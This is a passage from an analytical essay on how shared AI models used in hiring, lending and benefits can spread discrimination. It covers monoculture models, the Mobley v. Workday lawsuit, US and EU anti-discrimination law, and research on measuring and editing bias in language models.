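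Their argument assumes that rankings change over time, because a good algorithm will respond to recent performance and new qualifications. That assumption is the weakest part of their reply when the algorithm discriminates. An applicant can earn a new qualification but can't become younger. If a shared model marks people down for their age, it will still do so next year, and an applicant who has been out of work in the meantime may also have a weaker résumé.

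Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether fairness requires giving everyone some chance. The philosopher John Broome holds that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it, and that people with unequal claims should have chances in proportion to their claims. They question the claim about proportional chances, and say that even if it is right, a system that gives everybody some chance is not always closer to the ideal. If two people should have chances of 90% and 10% of getting a job, giving it to the first for certain is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

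That reply depends on one candidate having the better claim. In a name audit, both candidates have identical qualifications, so under Broome's less controversial principle they should have equal chances. A shared model that consistently ranks one name higher gives all the chances to the candidate with that name.

### Which applicants lose their jobs to others

Peng and Garg studied how sharing an algorithm changes who gets hired. In their model, each applicant has a true value *v* to employers, who see only an estimate of it that includes a random error *e*. Applicants rank the employers in a random order of preference. Each employer makes offers to everyone whose estimate is above a cutoff, and competition sets the cutoffs so that all the jobs are filled. An applicant gets a job if:

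one shared estimate: *v* + *e* > *c*

*n* separate estimates: *v* + max(*e₁*, …, *eₙ*) > *c′*

Here *c* and *c′* are the two cutoffs. With separate estimates, an applicant needs only one estimate above the cutoff, so their highest estimate decides the outcome. Because everyone has more chances of a high estimate, the cutoff is higher. As the number of employers grows, luck matters less and almost all the jobs go to the applicants with the highest true values.

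A die roll can represent the random error. In a large pool, half the applicants are strong and half are weak, and there are enough jobs for half the pool. A weak applicant's score is the roll, and a strong applicant's score is the roll plus one. If 20 employers share one roll for each applicant, about 58% of strong applicants and 42% of weak ones get jobs. If each employer rolls separately, a strong applicant needs just one six in 20 rolls to score seven, which a weak applicant can't reach. About 97% of strong applicants then get jobs.

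Half the applicants go without work whether employers share one estimate or each make their own, but the shared estimate leaves many more strong applicants jobless. But Peng and Garg show that everyone who gets a job under a shared estimate gets it at their favourite employer, because a score good enough for one employer is good enough for all. For some applicants, a shared estimate therefore raises the chance of getting their favourite job but lowers the chance of getting any job.

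These results assume that separate algorithms make independent errors, but real models share many of their errors. They also assume that extreme errors are rare. Hedden and Raghavan report, citing later work by Peng and Garg, that if extreme errors are common enough and there are many employers, hiring by separate algorithms becomes little better than a lottery.

Peng and Garg say their results do not address biases that monoculture could spread, but the die example can show what a shared bias would do. Suppose one in five of the strong applicants is older, and every employer deducts one point from older applicants' scores.

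| Strong applicants who get a job | One shared roll | Twenty separate rolls |
|---|---|---|
| All of them, with no age penalty | 58% | 97% |
| Older ones, with a one-point age penalty | 43% | 18% |

Separate rolls help strong applicants when there is no bias, but here they leave strong older applicants worse off than a shared roll would. Separate rolls remove most of the luck from the result, so it depends mainly on the applicant's ability minus the penalty. A one-point penalty makes a strong older applicant look exactly like a weak younger one.

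The outcome depends heavily on the size of the penalty. If it were half a point, strong older applicants would still rank above weak ones, and about 97% would get jobs under separate rolls. Using several different models can therefore overcome a small shared bias or make a larger one more damaging, even if the models' other errors are independent.

### The cost to employers

Employers might avoid some of these problems out of self-interest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* analyses a market in which employers choose their own sources of advice and then hire in random order. The main condition is, roughly, that every source is at least as likely to rank two candidates correctly as incorrectly. The total value of the people hired is then at least half of what the best combination of choices would achieve.

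The guarantee is weaker when the rankings are biased. If the right order may be only (1 − δ) times as likely as the wrong one, then:

best possible value / value achieved ≤ 1 + 1 / (1 − δ)²

With no bias, δ is 0 and the limit is 2. With δ = 0.2, the limit rises to about 2.56, so in the worst case the employers get only 39% of the best possible value. If the rankings can be wrong in any way, the worst-case loss can grow in proportion to the number of employers.

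The bound is also of little use for detecting discrimination between equally able people, because it measures only the value of those hired. If a model replaces every older applicant with a younger one of equal ability, the total value doesn't change.

Hedden and Raghavan use this result to argue that market forces limit the damage. An employer can profit by finding good candidates whom a shared algorithm has overlooked. But the employer has to suspect that the algorithm is wrong about them and have another way to judge them. An employer can't detect a small bias in its own results, so it may never look for these candidates.

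They do accept one objection to monoculture, that it can prevent employers from learning about people. If a shared system underrates a candidate and nobody hires them, nobody finds out that the estimate was wrong. They simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, in which employers always chose the person who looked best on the evidence so far. Employers who started with separate evidence made better choices than those who all started with the same evidence. They found that pooling everyone's evidence in one shared algorithm led to the best choices, but they doubt this would be practical.

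This failure to learn could especially hurt minorities. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of hiring data from a Fortune 500 company in which an algorithm that favoured candidates whose quality was uncertain selected a more diverse group than algorithms that ranked people by estimated quality. The estimates for minority candidates were more uncertain, so the company learned more by giving them a chance. A language model won't learn from an employer's hires unless somebody collects the results and uses them to change the model or its instructions.

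### When one person's loss is nobody's gain

The reply that the number of jobs is fixed applies to final hiring decisions but not always to screening. In the records that Bommasani and colleagues studied, pymetrics recommended everyone above its pass mark, however many there were. When employers share such a screen, the number of people who never reach a recruiter can rise even if the number of jobs stays the same. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that if complete monoculture is harmless, less extreme forms probably are too. But a screen with a pass mark is not just a milder version of a full ranking, because one person's failure doesn't allow another to pass.

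They extend their argument to credit because, they say, lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend. This is true of a lender that has run out of money, but a lender can also decide that too few applicants are safe and invest the money elsewhere. If ten lenders approve everyone below a given risk and share a model that wrongly rejects 10% of safe borrowers, that 10% can't get a loan from any of them. If the lenders' errors were independent, almost every safe borrower could get a loan from at least one. A shared model could therefore reduce how many people get credit, as well as change who gets it.

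Public benefits often depend on eligibility rather than competition. When an agency wrongly refuses a disability payment, another claimant doesn't necessarily get the money. Often only one agency can grant a benefit, so the claimant has no alternative even without monoculture. A shared model adds to the problem if the housing, disability and unemployment agencies all use it and make the same mistake about the same person. Programmes with a fixed budget and a waiting list are closer to the job market, since a wrongful refusal moves somebody else up the list.

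Medicine, which Hedden and Raghavan leave to future work, includes both cases where one patient's loss is another's gain and cases where it may not be. An emergency department with one free bed must put somebody first, so a model that wrongly lowers one patient's priority raises another's. But if a model fails to recommend a necessary test, the error may help nobody. The patient can seek a second opinion, but it is much less useful if it comes from the same model.

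A chatbot can give good advice to any number of people, so the argument that somebody has to lose doesn't apply. If a model gives a worse answer to someone who writes in a dialect, no other user gets a better one as a result. That user may try a second chatbot without knowing that it uses the same model. Still, being unable to get good advice from a chatbot is usually less serious than being unable to find work, because people can ask elsewhere.

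### Mixing models or correcting them

When jobs or other goods are in fixed supply, sharing a model does not by itself exclude more people or make those excluded more likely to belong to a particular group. But it can determine which people are excluded and keep excluding the same ones. This part of Creel and Hellman's argument still holds, and it is most persuasive when a model penalises something an applicant cannot change.

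The cause of the exclusion determines which remedy will work. If one model marks down two-column résumés and others don't, choosing among the models at random will give applicants who use that format a chance somewhere. If all the models mark down older applicants, a random choice will still select a biased one. Randomness may prevent the same older person from losing every time, but older applicants as a group will keep losing jobs until developers or employers correct the bias.

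## Whether lawsuits and complaints are enough

Discrimination law still applies when an employer uses a model to read applications. A rejected applicant can complain to an agency or sue, and an employer can't expect to escape liability by blaming its software. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), Connecticut has expressly barred employers from using AI as a defence since October 2026. If these remedies work, a further duty on developers to search for discrimination may add little.

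People who think lawsuits and complaints are enough can point out that a case often helps more people than those who bring it. Thirteen workers at one power plant brought *Griggs*, and their victory in 1971 set the rule for every employer that the statute covers. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, which makes small losses worth pursuing. A disparate-impact claim relies on group statistics, so nobody has to prove a recruiter's motive. One judgment against the maker of a popular product can force a change for all its customers.

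Courts also have some advantages over a developer that tests a model in advance. They can examine what a system did to real people under an employer's actual instructions, and each side can challenge the other's evidence. The law also protects every group. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that members of a majority group don't have to meet a higher standard of proof. A white applicant marked down by a newer model must therefore meet the same standard as a Black applicant marked down by GPT-3.5-turbo.

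### Mobley v. Workday

The main test of these claims is a lawsuit against Workday, which sells software for managing job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using that software and got none of them. Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections allegedly came within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which may have signalled his race. Mobley complained to the EEOC in June 2021, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). He later sued Workday but none of the employers, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* dates the lawsuit to 21 February 2023.

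American discrimination statutes mainly cover employers, employment agencies and their agents. The court dismissed the first version of Mobley's complaint against Workday, but in July 2024 it decided that Workday could be an agent, though not an employment agency. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that employers had plausibly delegated their usual task of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday. The court rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so the case continued as one about disparate impact.

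In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants over forty to join the age claim. Workday had objected that employers use its features differently and that applicants have different qualifications. Lin replied that all the applicants shared the central question of whether the system has a disparate impact on people over forty (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). Workday had also told the court that its system handled about 1.1 billion rejected applications in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. Lin did not accept the group's size as a reason to withhold notice of the case from its members. But Mobley needed only plausible allegations at this stage, and the ruling only meant that other applicants would receive a notice.

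The plaintiffs have since expanded the case. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* sums up an order of March 2026 as "not much, carry on". Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026 did more, letting claims under California law proceed even for applicants living elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in California. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, that law makes Workday directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin also allowed a claim that the tools screen out people with disabilities by using proxies such as medical leave. She dismissed an Asian American applicant's race claim without ruling on its merits, because the applicant had added it without permission.

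Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Workday failed in July to get an immediate appeal of a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age statute. Two federal appeals courts, which cover six other states, have held that applicants can't bring such claims. Age is the trait on which all ten language models tested by Bone and colleagues were biased in the same direction, so applicants in those states may have no federal disparate-impact claim for one of the clearest biases that models share.

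The plaintiffs asked the court in September to certify nationwide classes. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and also asked Judge Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. The company calls the claims false and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

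So far, the case supports the objection more on the law than on the facts. One rejected applicant with no inside knowledge persuaded a court that a software company may be liable for tools that many employers use. But five and a half years after his complaint to the EEOC, nobody has established in court whether those tools disadvantage any group.

### Learning that a model was used

Few people have sued over AI in hiring. Experts cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) suggest this is because the technology is complex and many applicants don't know that an employer used it.

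People who join a lawsuit may still not know whether AI assessed them. To belong to the age-discrimination group in *Mobley*, applicants must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday argues that the overwhelming majority have no evidence of this, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Each employer decides whether to switch the features on, so applicants can't tell whether they were used just from having applied through Workday's site.

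Applicants would need to learn that the employer used recruiting software with AI in it, and then which general-purpose model that software ran on. The employer itself may not know. New York City requires employers to tell candidates about certain automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but Mills reports that a state audit in December 2025 found fault with the enforcement.

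### Finding someone to compare

A claimant often tries to show that a similar person from another group was treated better. According to the EEOC's complaint against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, for example, one applicant gave her real date of birth and was rejected. She then sent the same application with a later date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. The EEOC alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000.

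That worked because the software applied a fixed rule. Language models are less predictable. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5-turbo called back only the white candidate in 953 pairs, but race explains only the surplus of 510, or 54% of them. American civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, so even a Black applicant who could see the matching application would only just meet that standard.

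Real applicants can't see how the model would have treated the same application from someone of another race. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected roughly 2,400 of the Black candidates in total, and one who knew only of the rejection would have about a one in five chance of being right to blame race. For GPT-5.4-mini, which showed no clear race gap, even seeing a matched pair with different outcomes would not be evidence of bias against either group.

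A long run of rejections is not much better evidence of discrimination than a single one. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each application independently had a 7.6% chance of an offer, someone who sent 100 would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting none. Such a run suggests that the rejections share a cause, but that cause could be a weak résumé, a poor choice of vacancies or a biased model.

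### Proving a two-point gap

Suppose a model advances 50% of one group and 48% of another. A statistical test needs enough applicants to distinguish this gap from chance. By the usual convention, it should have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

With *p₁* = 0.50 and *p₂* = 0.48, this gives 7.84 × 0.4996 / 0.0004, or about 9,800 applicants per group. No single claimant has that many, and few employers do for one kind of job. A gap of ten percentage points would require fewer than 400 per group, so lawsuits over large disparities are much more practical.

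A vendor with millions of applicants could easily detect a two-point gap, but claimants first have to get the data. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over the results of its bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege protected the results because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday can still tell the public that it tests its products rigorously. The article, written by lawyers at a firm that advises employers, recommends that companies arrange their bias testing this way.

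The judge also found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data, so the plaintiffs could not get it from Workday. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. The data they did obtain contains no ages, according to Workday, so their expert did not analyse age, even though 15,000 people have joined the age claim.

A general-purpose model makes one part of this step easier, since anyone can rent access to it and run a name test. If 5.8% of pairs split, as they did for GPT-3.5-turbo, detecting a two-point gap takes about 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or 1,100 matched pairs. Running them costs far less than years of litigation over records. The test would still need the model version used to assess the claimant and the employer's instructions, whose wording can change the result. Developers retire old versions, and could easily retire the relevant one before the lawsuit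 ends.

### Connecting the gap to the model and a defendant

Under the age statute, the plaintiffs have to identify a specific practice and show that it caused the disparity. Workday says recruiters make the decisions. It also points out that the plaintiffs, in their declarations, describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

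This comparison weighs against the plaintiffs but doesn't rule out discrimination by the software. Most applications fail wherever people apply, and people who join such a lawsuit are likely to have failed unusually often, so their records alone could not reveal a gap of two points. A useful comparison would also include successful applicants and measure the gap between older and younger people at both sets of employers. The plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation, which also weighs against them.

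A deployer's instructions, the vendor's software and the underlying model might all contribute to a single gap in outcomes between groups. Under Title VII, a court may treat the whole decision process as one practice if claimants show that its parts can't be separated for analysis. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act has no such clause. With a general-purpose model, claimants can sometimes separate the parts themselves by keeping the instructions fixed and changing the model, or the reverse.

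They must also find someone the law can hold liable. The employer is the obvious defendant, and the rulings in *Mobley* make the vendor a possible one. Holding the model's developer liable would require extending those rulings. Workday may be an agent because employers allegedly delegated hiring tasks to it, but an employer that has never heard of the model inside its software has hardly delegated hiring to that model's developer. Workday may also be liable under California law for its own part in hiring on employers' behalf, but a developer could reply that it only supplied a tool for handling text.

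### One judgment for many people

When one model screens every applicant, its discrimination has a common cause, which makes the harm systemic and can also make a class action easier to bring. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together because thousands of local managers had decided pay and promotion at their own discretion. The Court contrasted this with a biased test given to every applicant, which would raise a question common to the whole class. Lin cited that passage when she allowed the age group to go ahead.

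Workday replies that its three disputed features came from two companies, used different training data and ran under each customer's own settings. Those differences make the case look more like *Dukes*. The argument would be even stronger for a general-purpose model that each employer instructs differently. A court might then certify a separate class for each employer or recruiting product, and the groups could become too small for anyone to detect the gap.

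Who benefits from a win depends on the type of lawsuit. People have to opt in to the age claim in *Mobley*. Workday speculated that the eligible group might include hundreds of millions of people. If it included only 100 million, the 15,000 who joined would be about one in 6,700. The proposed classes would normally cover everyone who fits the definition, although members may be able to opt out. If a court order or settlement required Workday to change its software, applicants at many of the 11,500 organisations that use it could benefit without having joined the lawsuit.

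Such an order would bind only the defendant. If the bias came from a general-purpose model, rival recruiting products, lenders and clinics using the same model could continue unchanged. The developer might correct the model after hearing about the judgment, but the order would not require it to. The vendor could comply by switching to another model, which might have a different bias.

### The retreat from disparate impact in the United States

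Disparate-impact claims matter especially for models because direct discrimination claims in American law usually require proof of intent. A model that scores an applicant lower because of a name can treat that person differently by race even if nobody intended it. In the lawsuit against Workday, the court dismissed the intentional discrimination claim early but let the disparate-impact claim proceed.

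In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to limit their use of disparate impact as far as possible. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the order led both the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact violated the Constitution because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The department interprets the law as covering only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

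*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes three limits that the Department of Justice proposed on disparate impact claims. An employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. A claimant would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and would also have to identify a less problematic alternative that serves the employer equally well.

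These limits affect some claims about models much more than others. An employer that tells a model to mark down gaps in work history could easily defend the instruction as rational, and a woman who took time out to raise children would probably lose her claim. But claimants could prove that names cause a disparity by swapping the names on applications. They could also readily offer an alternative, because an employer can delete names before the model reads the applications and should lose no useful information. Deleting graduation years might also hide applicants' ages, though a long work history would still reveal them.

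The opinion doesn't amend Title VII or bind courts, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes. Private lawsuits and claims under state law remain available, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). A judge who finds the opinion persuasive could still adopt its limits, and employers will probably cite it.

Private claimants have also lost some help from the government. The EEOC supported Mobley with a brief in 2024, though Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) observes that the agency had never filed its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, even before the executive order. (The firm may not count the EEOC's suit against iTutorGroup because the alleged age limit was a fixed rule.) The loss of data could matter more. Since 1966 the EEOC had required employers to report the race and sex of their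 workers, and it checked the reports for signs of discrimination. It voted in July 2026 to propose ending the requirement (Law360, *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*) and in December voted 2–1 to end it (Hsu 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). In *Mobley*, reports of this kind on Workday's own staff were among the few demographic records that the judge ordered the company to produce. They were relevant because Workday uses the same tools itself.

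Since the EEOC now puts direct discrimination first, it could start with the recent models that slightly favour Black candidates. Like Mobley, it would have difficulty proving that anyone intended the result.

### Complaints and group actions in the EU

EU law removes some of these obstacles. Claimants don't have to prove intent to show direct discrimination. They only have to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none. An applicant might present a published audit showing that a model penalizes applicants for their age, along with evidence that the employer used that model. National courts decide whether such facts are enough.

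An employer's secrecy can count against it. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that if workers could not tell how their pay was calculated, and women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the pay system did not discriminate. The same reasoning could apply to an unexplained ranking by a model, but the workers in *Danfoss* could compare their pay with their colleagues'. Rejected job applicants may lack comparable information, because the Court held in *Meister* (2012) that they have no right to learn whom the employer hired, or why. An employer's refusal to disclose anything can still help to support a presumption of discrimination.

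The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly harms them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer could truthfully answer that the model rated the applicant's experience as weak, but the applicant still wouldn't know whether the model would rate the same experience higher on a résumé with a different name.

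Data-protection law may come closer to giving job applicants the missing comparison. In a 2025 case about a woman who was refused a mobile-phone contract after an automated credit check, the Court of Justice suggested that a company could explain a decision by showing how different personal data would have changed it. But the right to an explanation covers automated decisions, so it may not help when a recruiter weighs the model's advice along with other evidence.

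Some people will need an institution to act for them. Every EU country has an equality body, a public organisation that helps victims of discrimination. Under the AI Act, the bodies that a country designates for this purpose can request the documentation the Act requires for high-risk systems. If the documents don't settle whether discrimination occurred, the body can ask the market regulator to organise a test of the system. This avoids the problem of privileged tests in *Mobley*, at least for documents the Act requires. But the power covers high-risk uses such as hiring, so an equality body could examine a recruiting product but not a general chatbot built on the same model. In 2025 the European Commission also proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring, which would delay much of the documentation.

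Two directives from 2024 gave member states until June 2026 to empower equality bodies to investigate and to take part in court cases. Each state can choose whether its equality body sues on behalf of victims, supports their lawsuits or brings cases in its own name to defend the public interest, which is the only option that helps when no victim comes forward.

The EU also lets approved organisations bring representative actions for consumers, and the AI Act is among the laws they can enforce this way. To ask a court to stop a practice, an organisation doesn't need the consent of individual consumers or proof that any of them suffered a loss. These actions could help bank customers or chatbot users whom a model serves badly. Job applicants are not normally consumers, so the remedy largely excludes hiring, the field with the most evidence about discriminatory models.

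### Harms that have no claimant

Sometimes nobody can identify the victims of discrimination. In the example of the one-point gap, 50,000 of the 4.55 million rejected applicants would have received a callback without the bias. American courts have sometimes divided compensation in such cases among everyone who might have lost a job. If each lost callback were worth $500, the total would be $25 million, or about $5.50 for each rejected applicant. Nobody would sue for that sum alone. A class action could recover it, but only if somebody first discovered the gap and applicants to all the employers could sue the same defendant.

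Other people have been exposed to a biased model without suffering a loss that a court would recognise. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned 8,185 people whose credit files wrongly flagged them as possible matches for terrorists or other suspects. The Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them could not claim damages over the flags in federal court, because the company had not sent their files to any lender or other business during the period at issue. By the same logic, someone who never applied would have no claim, even if a model would have marked them down. Members of a group that a model's text demeans would have the same problem.

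EU law is more open to cases without an identified victim. In *Feryn* (2008), a Belgian equality body sued a company whose director had said publicly that it would not hire immigrants as fitters because customers objected to them. No rejected applicant took part, but the Court of Justice held that the statement was direct discrimination because it could deter people from applying, and that national law may let an equality body sue in such cases. The director's statement was public, but an equality body would have to test a model to find out whether it had a case.

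The hardest case for lawsuits is a bias that many models share, such as the slight tilt against white applicants in the later models that Gao and colleagues tested. Each employer and developer would be responsible for only part of the resulting gap. An employer could show that its own disparity was too small to distinguish from chance, and a developer could show that most of the affected applicants never encountered its model.

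## Whether the developer or the deployer should answer for discrimination

A lawsuit can begin only after a model has harmed somebody. People who think that is too late may still want preventive rules to apply to each use of a model rather than to the model itself. They think the employer, bank or clinic using the model should check for discrimination, with help from the company that sold it the software.

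### The argument for regulating each use

The argument has three premises:

1. Whether an output discriminates depends on its context.
2. The developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every use.
3. The deployer knows the job, the applicants and the law that protects them.

Suppose a model ignores names and advances 60% of applicants with a degree and 20% of those without. In one city, half the applicants in each of two ethnic groups have degrees, so the model advances 40% of both groups. In another city, 70% of one group and 30% of the other have degrees, so the same model advances 48% of the first group and 32% of the second, an impact ratio of 0.67. Whether the employer can justify that result depends on whether the job requires a degree, which the developer has no way of knowing.

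In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) go through several technical definitions of fairness and conclude that nobody can make a general-purpose language model fair across all its uses. One of their reasons is a 2021 result by Lechner and colleagues, that no nontrivial model can perform fairly on every population it might be used on. A tool that predicts reoffending usually serves one jurisdiction, so its makers can test it on the people who live there, but a general-purpose language model has no such target population.

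Different uses also need different information. A lender may want to keep an applicant's sex out of a decision, but a doctor often needs to know a patient's sex. Removing all knowledge of sex from the model would make the loan decision fairer but the medical advice worse.

A hiring process can be unfair even when each model in it passes men and women at the same rate. Suppose an employer uses one model to judge technical skill and another to judge communication, and interviews only applicants who pass both. Out of 100 men and 100 women, each model passes 50 men and 50 women. If 40 men but only 20 women pass both, women get interviews at half the rate of men, an impact ratio of 0.5.

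These are good reasons to distrust any developer that certifies its model as fair for every use, but much weaker reasons to excuse developers from testing. It is wrong in almost any job to prefer one of two applications that differ only in the applicant's name, so a developer can test for that without knowing the vacancy. The argument from context is therefore strong for disparate impact but fairly weak for direct discrimination.

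Anthis and colleagues don't excuse developers either. They want developers to share information about how people use their models and how the models respond, so that outsiders can run realistic tests. They say they did not develop their claims mathematically, and they leave open how far a model could partly satisfy a standard of fairness.

### What the deployer cannot see or change

An employer that rents access to a model can't inspect its training data or retrain it. It also sees only its own applicants, who are usually too few to reveal a small gap between groups. If the developer corrects the model, every product built on it changes.

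Nobody needs the training data to find a gap between groups, which weakens the point about training data. An employer can run a name test and then rewrite its instructions, remove the names or try another model. But it can't remove the bias from the model itself, and switching won't help much with the age and dialect penalties that many models share.

The company that sells the recruiting software is often better placed to answer for discrimination than the model's developer or the employer, because it chooses the model, writes most of its instructions and handles applications for many employers. Asking whether the developer or the deployer should be responsible tends to leave this company out.

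A developer can also do damage by changing every product at once. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of people of varied race and sex even when users asked for historical scenes, such as European soldiers from a period when nearly all were white men. This variety might be welcome in pictures for a careers brochure, but applying it to every request gave some users historically inaccurate images.

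### Realistic instructions and an edit inside the model

Karvonen and Marks (2025) provide evidence for both sides in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They added names that signalled race and sex to 111 real information technology résumés and asked models whether to interview each candidate. The instructions always told the models not to discriminate.

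With short instructions, four open models had race gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's public careers page. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

The gap in these commercial models disappeared when they had to reason before answering. It came back when the instructions limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates, although that test used an older Claude model. Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the signal of race or sex changed, but none of its explanations mentioned either.

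This is strong evidence that deployers have to test. The description of Meta changed Mistral's gap by 9 points, while the race gaps of the fourteen models that Gao and colleagues audited differ by at most about 5 points. A developer that tested only bare instructions would have missed this effect. The gap is also large enough for an employer with a few hundred applicants from each group to notice.

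But the developers can't blame the employers' wording alone. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates, whichever model the researchers used and whether the company was Meta, General Motors or Palantir. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. The added detail seems to have brought out a tendency the models already shared.

Karvonen and Marks then changed the open models from the inside. While a language model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over texts about each of two groups, such as white and Black people, and used the difference between the averages to find a "direction" that tracks race. At every layer of the model, they then applied this edit:

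*v′* = *v* − (*v·u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the list of numbers before the edit, *v′* is the list after it, *u* is the direction (scaled to length 1), and *v·u* measures how far the text lies along that direction. The value *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If texts with white names average 3 on this measure and texts with Black names average 1, the edit sets every text to 2, so the model can no longer use that measure to tell the groups apart. The researchers did the same for sex.

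The edit usually reduced the gaps to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. It also worked when the résumés had no names and signalled race through an affiliation with a historically Black college. An employer that only deleted names would have missed that signal. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point in two models, by 1.1 points in a third and by 3.7 in the fourth.

The worst remaining gaps could still be as large as the one in GPT-3.5-turbo, so the edit doesn't replace testing. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black with white candidates and women with men, and did not look at age or disability. In a related experiment they cite, Nguyen and Tan used an internal edit that removed about half of the racial bias in two small models but worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed.

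A software company that runs an open model on its own computers could apply such an edit itself, but one that rents a commercial model would need the developer to do so. Because the edit is made while the model runs, a developer could in principle offer it as a setting, on for hiring and off for medicine. That would partly answer the objection that each use needs different information. Anthis and colleagues had thought that changing a model so precisely for a single task was infeasible with the methods of 2024.

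Vohra and Ravikiran audited newer models with different résumés and instructions, so a description of a company's culture might still produce a gap in those models.

### What developers' tests leave out

Developers usually publish a report, often called a system card, with a new model, and many of these reports include a bias test. OpenAI and Anthropic both used a set of questions called BBQ in their 2025 reports on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. A typical question describes two people and asks which of them did something, without giving enough information to tell. The test measures whether the model picks the person who fits a stereotype.

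A good score on BBQ is worth having, but Anthis and colleagues point out that it doesn't establish fairness. GPT-4 did well on questions like BBQ's, yet Bai and colleagues found stereotypes in its word associations and decisions. These questions don't measure callbacks, salary estimates or how a model treats an applicant who writes in a dialect.

Tests of decisions can also be too simple. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic published a set of short scenarios, such as a request for credit, in which a sentence asking the model not to discriminate removed most of the bias. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this result when they used the scenarios as one of their simple tests, but they found that similar sentences failed once they added realistic detail. A developer can't test every employer's instructions, but it could test a few hundred varied and realistic ones and report the worst results as well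 as the average.

### The EU's rules for high-risk uses

The AI Act already regulates some uses in this way. Its list of high-risk systems includes those for recruitment, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. The company that puts such a system on the market must examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination, take steps to correct them, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must assign competent people to that oversight, monitor the system and tell applicants about its use. A bank must also assess how a credit-scoring system will affect fundamental rights before using it, but most private employers don't have to make such an assessment for recruitment systems.

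These duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists recruitment and creditworthiness among the uses covered by the 2027 date. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready.

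According to Cooley, a type of system lawfully on sale before the deadline can stay on sale without meeting the new obligations if its design does not change significantly. Recruiting software sold in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, although replacing its language model might count as a significant change.

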